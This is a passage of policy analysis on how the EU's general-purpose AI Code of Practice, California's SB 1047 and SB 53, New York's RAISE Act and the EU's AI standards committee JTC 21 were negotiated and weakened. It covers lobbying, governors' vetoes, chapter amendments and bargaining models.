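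Developers complained about paperwork, and the third draft went back to a yearly review of the framework. It also added an assessment, potentially more useful to the AI Office, that a company would have to send within four weeks of notifying the office of a new model with systemic risk. The assessment would cover the company's forecasts of the model's capabilities, any test results and its planned safeguards. The company would have to send updates if serious risks arose during development.

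This early assessment is missing from the final text. Samwald and colleagues kept a yearly review of both adequacy and adherence, although Torchio and Goodger say that adequacy assessments were removed altogether. In Zacherl's copy, signatories also promise safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle", although Torchio and Goodger say that the final text has no safeguards during development. The AI Office mainly lost an early view of models that companies had not yet released, which is the kind of private knowledge it has most trouble getting elsewhere.

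#### When reports reach the AI Office

Signatories must write a report on each model, with the results of their risk assessment and their reasons for releasing it. The first draft required them to send it to the AI Office before they put the model on the market. Developers feared this implied that they needed approval. The second draft made the report due at release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The third draft dropped that encouragement.

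The final text has the same deadline but allows a delay of up to 15 working days if a company acts in good faith and sends an interim report first. Torchio and Goodger consider this a dangerous gap because regulators may learn about a new capability too late to prevent harm. They want companies to share interim reports before release. The text supports their objection, since the AI Office can read the full report only after the developer has made the decision that the report is meant to justify.

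Other duties became stricter over the same months. The second draft left companies to judge how fast to report a serious incident. The third draft set deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity incidents, and ten or fifteen for most other harms. It also tripled the time companies must keep incident records, to 36 months. The drafters noted broad agreement that incident reporting was important, which may be why this part of the Code received little attention.

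### The dispute over influence

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on insider interviews and leaked lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, and nearly half of the companies invited were American. About 350 other organisations had no access to them. The investigators' sources said the organisers did not circulate the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

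The other participants attended crowded online meetings where they could not speak freely or post comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

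The Commission had never hidden the developer workshops, which appear in the opening statements of the second and third drafts. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

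The workshops can reasonably be defended, since only a few companies could explain how they test models with systemic risk, and a meeting of several hundred people is a poor place to discuss those tests. The missing minutes are harder to defend, because without them nobody else could contradict what the developers told the chairs. Most of the benefit of having a second informed party was therefore lost.

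The developers' main written argument was that the drafts went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. Google and Microsoft argued this in papers sent to member states, and Meta did so in public. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the next draft made this change. Critics on the other side also appealed to the Act. The CAIDP, a digital-rights group whose members sat on three of the working groups, said that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit" of the law.

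The drafting was least open in its last months. Nemitz and Oueslati reported at the end of June that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They argued that some in the EU had made signatures the measure of the Code's success, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. A civil society participant had already told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies, and that the drafters would therefore give them enough to get them to sign.

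These accounts come from people who wanted a stricter Code. Torchio and Goodger also wanted one, and they thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, which both took part in the debate, but they are less critical. They conclude that the Commission "for the most part, skilfully managed" an inclusive process, though transparency declined from around the time of the third draft, and they call the result an acceptable compromise. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, found that the final text had adopted most of its advice. This is some evidence that the largest companies were not the only ones heard, but it is limited because the coalition includes developers as well as civil society groups.

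### Who signed

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon and IBM also signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta's complaint had hardly changed since the winter. Meta had attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach", and in February 2025 its top lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. The drafters then made considerable changes, but Meta still refused to sign. Either the changes fell short of what Meta wanted or its decision had little to do with the wording, as Nemitz and Oueslati suspected before the final text came out.

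xAI's signature on the safety and security chapter alone is more informative. The company called the copyright provisions an overreach and rejected the rest of the Code, yet accepted the chapter with the external evaluations and model reports. This matches what a nonprofit worker told Corporate Europe Observatory, that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. An industry paper had called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

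Splitting the Code into chapters let xAI accept the safety chapter without the copyright chapter. If the Commission had required companies to sign all the chapters or none, as in Chen and Eraslan's package deals, it might have lost xAI's safety commitments because of the copyright chapter. But other companies could have demanded the same choice, and the Commission would then have had less hope of using the popular chapters to win consent for the unpopular one.

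### Information, threats and politics

The drafters made many concessions to developers, and there are at least three possible explanations. Developers may have given the drafters accurate information that they lacked. The drafters may have feared that companies would refuse to sign. Or the Commission may have come to want a laxer text for political reasons.

The drafters' notes include a few good examples of how information influenced the drafting. The first draft required a company to send the AI Office the same report it used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that this could lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The drafters removed the requirement. The warning is plausible, but it also suited the companies. It concerned their inner workings, which outsiders know little about, and the chairs had no obvious way to check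 it.

Another correction concerned the second draft's requirement that companies compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards. Commenters pointed out that some safeguards are part of the model's initial training and cannot simply be switched off, and the third draft required the comparison only where appropriate. This claim was easier to verify because a chair such as Bengio could judge it without trusting the company that made it.

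Some respondents objected to estimating the computing power for a training run in advance. The drafters kept the duty, replying in the second draft that training runs are so expensive that companies were unlikely to start one without a reasonable estimate. The cheap-talk models imply that drafters with knowledge of their own need to concede less to the other side's claims, and this is a small example.

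Many of the other recorded objections are that a duty exceeds the Act or is too burdensome. The first complaint involves no private knowledge, since anyone can read the Act. The second rests on private knowledge of the company's own costs, which every company has a reason to exaggerate. The notes often report that developers were "concerned" about a burden and that the drafters eased it, but they seldom include a figure for the burden.

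The evidence that threats won concessions is largely their timing. Meta publicly refused to sign and Google expressed doubts in February 2025, and the third draft, with its concessions on discrimination and copyright, followed in March. But the second draft, in December 2024, had already narrowed external evaluation, postponed the model reports and dropped the requirement to share internal ones. Public threats made in February can't explain those changes. The possibility of refusal might explain them, because the Code was voluntary from the start and the drafters already knew that companies could decline to sign.

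The signatures don't show whether the concessions were necessary. Google cast doubt on its participation and later signed, which fits Matthews's account of a threat that wins a compromise. But it fits equally well with Google having been willing to sign the second draft. Meta refused to sign even after the concessions, but on Matthews's account that doesn't prove the drafters bargained badly.

The politics changed at almost the same time. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that regulation could "kill" AI, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code would create no "extra burden". In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the companies exploited the Commission's turn towards deregulation.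 But if the Commission wanted lighter rules anyway, it would have made similar concessions without any threat from Google or Meta.

The Commission would also have had a weaker fallback. Its threat to impose common rules under Article 56 was believable only if it seemed willing to do so, and its public enthusiasm for lighter regulation suggested that it wasn't. The political shift could therefore have strengthened the companies' threats even if no official ever told the chairs to soften a clause.

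The December concessions are the easiest to attribute to the developers' objections, because the drafters published their reasons and most of the political pressure came later. The early model assessment and the separate whistleblower commitment disappeared between March and July. Changes from that period are much harder to explain, because the Commission showed drafts only to selected companies and published no notes on what had changed. The minutes of the developer workshops and the draft those companies saw in June would show which clauses changed after which conversation, but not whether a company that said it could never sign was telling the truth.

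## How governors reshaped frontier AI laws in California and New York

Companies can decline to sign a voluntary code but have to obey a statute, so in California and New York the governors' refusals mattered most. Both legislatures passed strict bills on frontier models, the most advanced AI models of the day, and both governors objected. The two states ended up with nearly identical laws, much milder than either bill.

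### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's June version, which covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor accredited by a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's development cost, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

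In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if it changed. The company wanted the state to punish developers whose models caused harm, instead of policing their safety practices in advance, and it objected to the proposed Frontier Model Division. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions in August. The amended bill dropped the Division, replaced the June text's requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of "reasonable care", and largely confined fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin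 Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. OpenAI remained opposed.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The same Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September 2025, *SB 53* (2025), reproduces much of his veto message. In it, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it was not based on evidence about where AI was heading.

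Unlike the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, California's legislators evidently didn't know what Governor Newsom would accept, and his veto message was a poor guide for a second attempt. One of his main complaints implied that a new bill should cover more models, yet the law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest ones. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure, which would explain the mismatch.

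### A report that every side quoted

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025, the group published its report, which recommended public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Transformer notes the irony that these recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, apart from legal liability, which the report hardly discussed.

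The working group recalled that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and observed that AI developers have the fullest information about their own models. It argued that disclosure by developers would not be enough, because they do not fully understand the risks themselves, and that outside assessment was therefore needed.

From then on, nearly everyone used the report to support their arguments. The groups sponsoring Wiener's next bill matched the bill's clauses one by one to the report's recommendations. Anthropic cited its principle of "trust but verify". The trade associations quoted its warnings against thresholds based on a company's size and against careless disclosure of specific vulnerabilities. The report gave the parties a common account of the risks, so they could then argue about how to design the rules.

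It probably helped as much that Newsom had commissioned the report. He had demanded evidence and would have found it awkward to reject a bill that followed his own experts' advice. The report therefore gave Wiener a better idea of what Newsom would sign than the veto message had.

### How SB 53 changed before Newsom signed it

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, required large developers to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. It did not ban any model or require any particular safeguard. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored his first bill, sponsored this one with the Secure AI Project.

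The Assembly committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 16 July, sets out amendments that Wiener accepted from the committee. These made the bill stricter. A second set of amendments narrowed it on 5 September, near the end of the session. According to the committee's later analysis, these addressed opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Early July 2025 | After the committee's July amendments | After the September amendments |
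|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| First time a model reaches a danger threshold | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |

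The audits that opponents removed in September had been in the bill for only seven weeks. So had the $10 million penalty, which applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. According to its analysis, the committee added the audits because the working group had called for outside assessment and the bill had none.

The narrower list of incidents may be the larger loss. The July text required a developer to report any theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under the September text, a developer would not have to report a theft as an incident until somebody got hurt, even if a foreign government had stolen the model. Developers also no longer had to tell the state when a model crossed a danger threshold for the first time. Each developer sets these thresholds and runs the tests, so an agency has few other ways to find out.

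The September amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers and auditors without them. They replaced public reports on the risks of models used internally with confidential summaries and stopped cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

Despite these concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, and saw no need for a special whistleblower law. They also objected to having any revenue threshold, because a small company could build a dangerous model too. The higher threshold exempted companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the main duties, which left fewer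 companies with a reason to fight the bill, but it does not seem to have been for the trade associations' benefit.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom in August to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill included a small part of this request. California may accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own if they are at least as strict, but signing the EU's Code does not exempt a company from any of the bill's requirements.

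Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. It also wanted more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules, but it did not ask for audits. The September amendments had just removed one such power, which let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered.

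Both Anthropic and the sponsoring groups argued that SB 53 mostly required what large developers already did. This was better evidence about cost than companies usually give a legislature, because anyone could check it against the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. A company that publishes such a policy voluntarily can hardly claim that publishing one is ruinously expensive. However, a bill justified this way tends to require no more than current practice. Transformer concluded that, with the audits removed from the bill, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

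Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) dates Newsom's signature to 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Cameron and McCarty's work on vetoes predicts that a legislature will make concessions when it tries again, as California's did. Wiener may have conceded too much, though this is harder to judge. Newsom's own working group had recommended outside assessment, so the governor might well have signed a bill with audits that started in 2030.

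But Wiener could not be sure. In early September Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 that month at roughly 75 percent. Suppose the bill was worth 5 to its supporters with audits and 4 without them, and a veto was worth 0. If Newsom was certain to sign the weaker bill, sending him the stronger one made sense only if he was more than 80 percent likely to sign it. His veto of SB 1047 the year before had left supporters with nothing, so they had good reason to be careful.

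### Signing a bill on a promise to change it

A California governor can only accept or reject a bill as the legislature passed it. New York's governor can also sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to change it later. The bill that makes those changes is called a chapter amendment.

Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from a government-reform group, explains how these amendments work in New York. The governor, the leaders of both houses and the legislators who sponsored the bill negotiate in private. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes the amendment early in the next session. The deal is informal and has no legal force, and the original text is the law until the amendment replaces it. Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had blocked or vetoed an agreed amendment.

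Chapter amendments in New York were once used to correct drafting errors. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Governor Kathy Hochul had used them on about one in seven bills she received, twice her predecessor's rate. Some of these amendments removed a bill's main point. The practice moves the right to amend from 213 legislators debating in public to a handful of people deciding in private.

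The governor also controls when to decide on a bill. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the constitution gives a governor 10 days to decide, or 30 if the legislature has adjourned, but that by custom the legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it. Hochul's office has often asked for sensitive bills in December, when few people are paying attention and it is too late in the session for legislators to override a veto easily.

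The legislature had the legal power to override a veto. Vetoes in New York stand mostly because legislators don't use that power. Bragg and Mellins point out that Democrats had held enough seats to override for three sessions and had never done so. Richard Gottfried, who served in the Assembly for 52 years, called an override "the nuclear option" and said that governors have bigger bombs than legislators do.

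### The RAISE Act and the governor's rewrite

New York's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, came from Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* records that it passed on 12 June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a hundred deaths or serious injuries from a chemical weapon. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which could be a theft or control failure that had hurt nobody but clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also covered some smaller models trained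 on the outputs of larger ones, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used.

The RAISE Act had no audit requirement or whistleblower protections when it passed in June, though some accounts, including the law firm Cooley's summary *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), say that Hochul removed them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places both in earlier drafts, so legislators had given them up before Hochul proposed anything. The California committee made a similar mistake in July 2025, when it cited an earlier draft of the RAISE Act, which did require audits, as a reason to add audits to SB 53.

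Hochul responded on 9 December 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had crossed out the whole text and replaced it with a near copy of California's new law. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* quoted a person who had seen the proposal, who summed up her message as "Take it or leave it." Legislators had ten days to agree.

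| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not deploy them | No ban | No ban |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
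| What counts as an incident | Includes events that only raise the risk | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Technology companies had asked for a text like California's. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, argued that matching laws in the two states would in effect create a national standard. Yet Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences. Hochul seems to have valued matching California for its own sake, or at least more than the industry's detailed advice.

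Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky. In the week of the rewrite, a political action committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that it had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions, and these reports don't establish whether money influenced her.

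For some days there was no deal. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislative leaders would not accept a plain copy of California's law and that a veto looked likely. Hochul agreed to sign the bill on 19 December.

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what legislators recovered. They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts once a developer has good reason to believe that one has happened. New York requires safety frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" its risks, whereas California requires them to describe how it "approaches" those risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

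The recovered deadline is less impressive because the chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition of an incident, so New York will get faster reports about fewer events. The office is a more substantial gain, and neither the June bill nor California's law had anything like it. It can make rules, and developers pay its costs. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns it and whom the office can contact.

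Parts of the California text were also stricter than the New York bill they replaced. Developers must now publish a report with each new model, and the threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100. However, the amended law omits California's whistleblower protections.

Before Hochul signed the bill, failed talks would have meant no New York law, but once she had signed it, failure to pass the amendment would have left the June text in force, including the ban on dangerous deployments and the $30 million penalties. Legislators could therefore have kept the strict law by doing nothing, and under the bargaining models they should have done so if this had been their only dealing with the governor. Instead the Senate passed the amendment on 28 January 2026 by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the same margin as for the original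 bill. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the Assembly's vote to 11 March and Hochul's signature on the amendment to 27 March. By its own terms the June text took effect 90 days after she signed it, so the strict law nominally applied for about a week.

Legislators kept their word because they would need the governor again. MultiState remarks that no legislature has dared to break such a deal. A governor who could not trust these promises would veto more bills. An agency could have the same reason to keep a promise not to rewrite a developer's draft, but only if it expects to bargain with that developer many more times.

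### Why Hochul conceded anything

The procedures in the two states differed mainly after the final vote in the legislature.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the text | Wiener and the sponsoring groups | Gounardes and Bores, then the governor |
| Who could amend it | Committees and both houses, until the final vote | The same until June, then the governor and legislative leaders in private |
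| Whose approval it needed | Both houses and the governor | Both houses and the governor, twice |
| The fallback | No state law on frontier models | No New York law, but California's still applied |

Unlike Newsom, who could only wait for a better bill, Hochul could write one. Romer and Rosenthal's model implies that making the last proposal is a large advantage, and the final RAISE Act largely fits this. Hochul removed the deployment ban and the spending threshold, and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. But in the model the other side gets nothing beyond its fallback, whereas Hochul made several concessions to the legislators.

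California's law explains much of this. It can be placed at 3 on the strictness scale, the same as Hochul's ideal point, with the legislators' ideal point at 7. If no other state had regulated frontier models, the fallback would have been 0, and the legislators would probably have accepted a copy of California's law as a real improvement. But the large developers already had to follow California's law, so the fallback was close to 3 and a copy offered the legislators almost nothing. Lapowsky notes that its main effect would have been to let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of her sources saw little difference between signing the rewrite and vetoing the bill.

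Copying California's law might even have been worse than a veto. The legislators considered that law a floor, and a second state adopting it word for word would have made it look like a ceiling. Bragg and Mellins report that once a governor has signed a bill with parts removed, advocates find it hard to revive those parts. After a veto, Gounardes and Bores could have reintroduced the whole bill in January.

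Hochul therefore had to add something if she wanted a law to sign, and she seems to have wanted one. A veto would have been embarrassing because she faced reelection in 2026, nearly every senator had voted for the bill, and she was publicly criticising Washington for failing to protect people from AI.

Legislators still had reason to take Governor Hochul's veto threat seriously. Bragg and Mellins describe how she twice proposed sweeping late changes to another popular bill, the Grieving Families Act, declined to negotiate, and vetoed it both times. Legislators could not know whether she would do the same to the RAISE Act. She settled for most of what she had asked for. Cameron and colleagues found that American presidents did likewise in about half the cases where they had threatened a veto.

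Her concessions were also fairly minor. A company already preparing incident reports for California can send New York the same report sooner. The new office belongs to the governor's own administration, whereas the June bill would have sent incident reports to the separately elected attorney general as well as to a state agency. Hochul has since made use of the office. In September 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that she said the state could require an AI "kill switch", roughly the shutdown duty in the bill that Newsom vetoed. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that by November the office had opened registration for large developers and the attorney general had announced her own enforcement unit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

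Technical knowledge seems to have played little part in New York's final round. In her approval message, Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Anyone could check that objection by reading the bill. Developers may have told her more in private, but ten days was too short to investigate much, and California had already spent a year on the evidence and the definitions.

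This gave Hochul's proposal an advantage besides her veto. Workable definitions of a catastrophic risk or a critical incident take effort to write, and their quality is largely what Hirsch and Shotts call policy-specific. If legislators had gone back to their own text, they would have lost California's definitions and the convenience for companies of following one set of rules. Instead, they built on Hochul's copy of California's law, changing a deadline and a few words and adding an office.

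Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards fewer conflicting state rules, while Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country. Both descriptions are fair. Legislators in a third state would now negotiate their bill with two laws already in force or about to take effect, and would have even less reason to accept a copy of an existing law.

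## How consensus works in technical standards bodies

Committees of engineers, lawyers and consultants revise a draft technical standard until no important participant still objects. Nobody has to make a final decision to sign or refuse the text, as the governors of California and New York did. A participant who dislikes the draft can therefore gain considerable influence over it by continuing to object.

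The EU relies on standards committees for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which are AI products used in areas such as hiring, credit, policing, medical devices and critical infrastructure. Developers' private knowledge here is mostly about their products and compliance costs, and much less about what the most advanced models can do. A company that sells recruitment software knows how its product treats different groups of applicants and what it would cost to document every change. Outsiders find this hard to check, but the gap in knowledge is much smaller than it was during the six weeks when only Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview.

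### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. For example, it requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not define how much risk is acceptable.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, must supply the detail. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and amended the request in 2025. The Commission left out ETSI, the third European standards body. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of JTC 21, the Commission reportedly thought American and Chinese companies had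 gained the upper hand in ETSI.

| Stage | What happens | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission lists the subjects and legal requirements to cover | The Commission |
| Working group | Experts write a draft and settle objections | Any expert who takes part |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote and pass on comments from anyone interested | The working group, when it resolves the comments |
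| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final draft | Nobody |
| Assessment | The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its request | Nobody, but the Commission can turn the standard down |
| Citation | The Commission publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal | Nobody, but a member state or the European Parliament can object |

In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations cast the votes, and each follows the position its country's "mirror committee" has agreed. Consensus means, roughly, that no important interest keeps up a serious objection, which doesn't require unanimity. The working group's chair, called the convenor, has a lot of say over when consensus has been reached.

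The European Commission can reject a finished standard but does not draft it. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it could check whether a standard satisfied the law but could not interfere in its technical content. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without votes. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. JTC 21 therefore has a much better idea of what the Commission will accept than Scott Wiener had of what Governor Newsom would sign.

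### The legal value of a cited standard

Companies that follow a standard get a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. Most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a cited standard gives them guidance, and protection if an authority later disagrees with their assessment. The Code of Practice, which covers general-purpose models until standards exist, gives no such presumption.

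The EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required disclosure of harmonised standards. The Commission maintains that the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, which have no legal effect.

If the standards bodies fail, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which also bring a presumption of conformity. In principle this resembles the fallback behind the Code of Practice, since companies that stall may end up with rules they did not write.

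The Commission has done little to make that threat believable. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays but was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications only if it found the finished standards inadequate. A participant who preferred no standard could reasonably conclude that slow progress carried little risk.

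### Who can afford to attend

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people involved in the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together make up 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society groups. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143.

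The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the count is incomplete. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reported their membership, but corporate experts may well advertise this work more than civil servants do.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this a functional feature of technical standards. A year later it gave the Ombudsman a rather different reply, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login.

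These figures are closer than one would expect from the argument about them. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 45 percent were from neither companies nor consultancies, and a modest difference in who answered could make them a small majority. "Independents" may also include self-employed consultants, whom the campaigners would have counted with the companies and consultancies.

Many members contribute little. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Participants usually pay for their own travel and need time to learn the procedure. One nonprofit's expert waited nine months for access to the documents.

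A multinational can also join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described hearing similar points from people representing seven countries, who "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed at home, but a company can follow that rule and still influence several delegations by helping to form their positions. Britain's committee had 89 members, two of them from civil society.

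JTC 21's confidentiality rules make it harder to tell whose interests a participant represents. In meetings, people give a name and a country, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients. Even the Commission says the platform shows it only which national body appointed an expert. In the cheap-talk models, a listener discounts a statement according to the speaker's bias, but that is difficult when the listener doesn't know who employs the speaker. Seven people who repeat one company's view can also look like seven independent sources.

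Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including publishing affiliations and minutes. The Commission answered that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

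The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews standards in a meaningful way, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission's point about expertise is a good reason not to ban people with a conflict of interest, but a weak reason to keep their employers' names secret.

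### Who holds the pen

According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work for a long time, drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the group then discusses that company's text. By being ready first, the company gets much of the benefit of a proposal right without having been granted one.

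Drafters often start from an existing text, because CEN and CENELEC have agreements to give priority to the work of their global counterparts, ISO and IEC, where it meets European needs. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were very similar to ISO/IEC texts. Of seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor, six had an editor who represented a company.

This led to a long fight over quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. American technology companies wanted to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

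Opponents objected that the standard dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. They also objected that "risk" in the standard meant risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and depart from the rest. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

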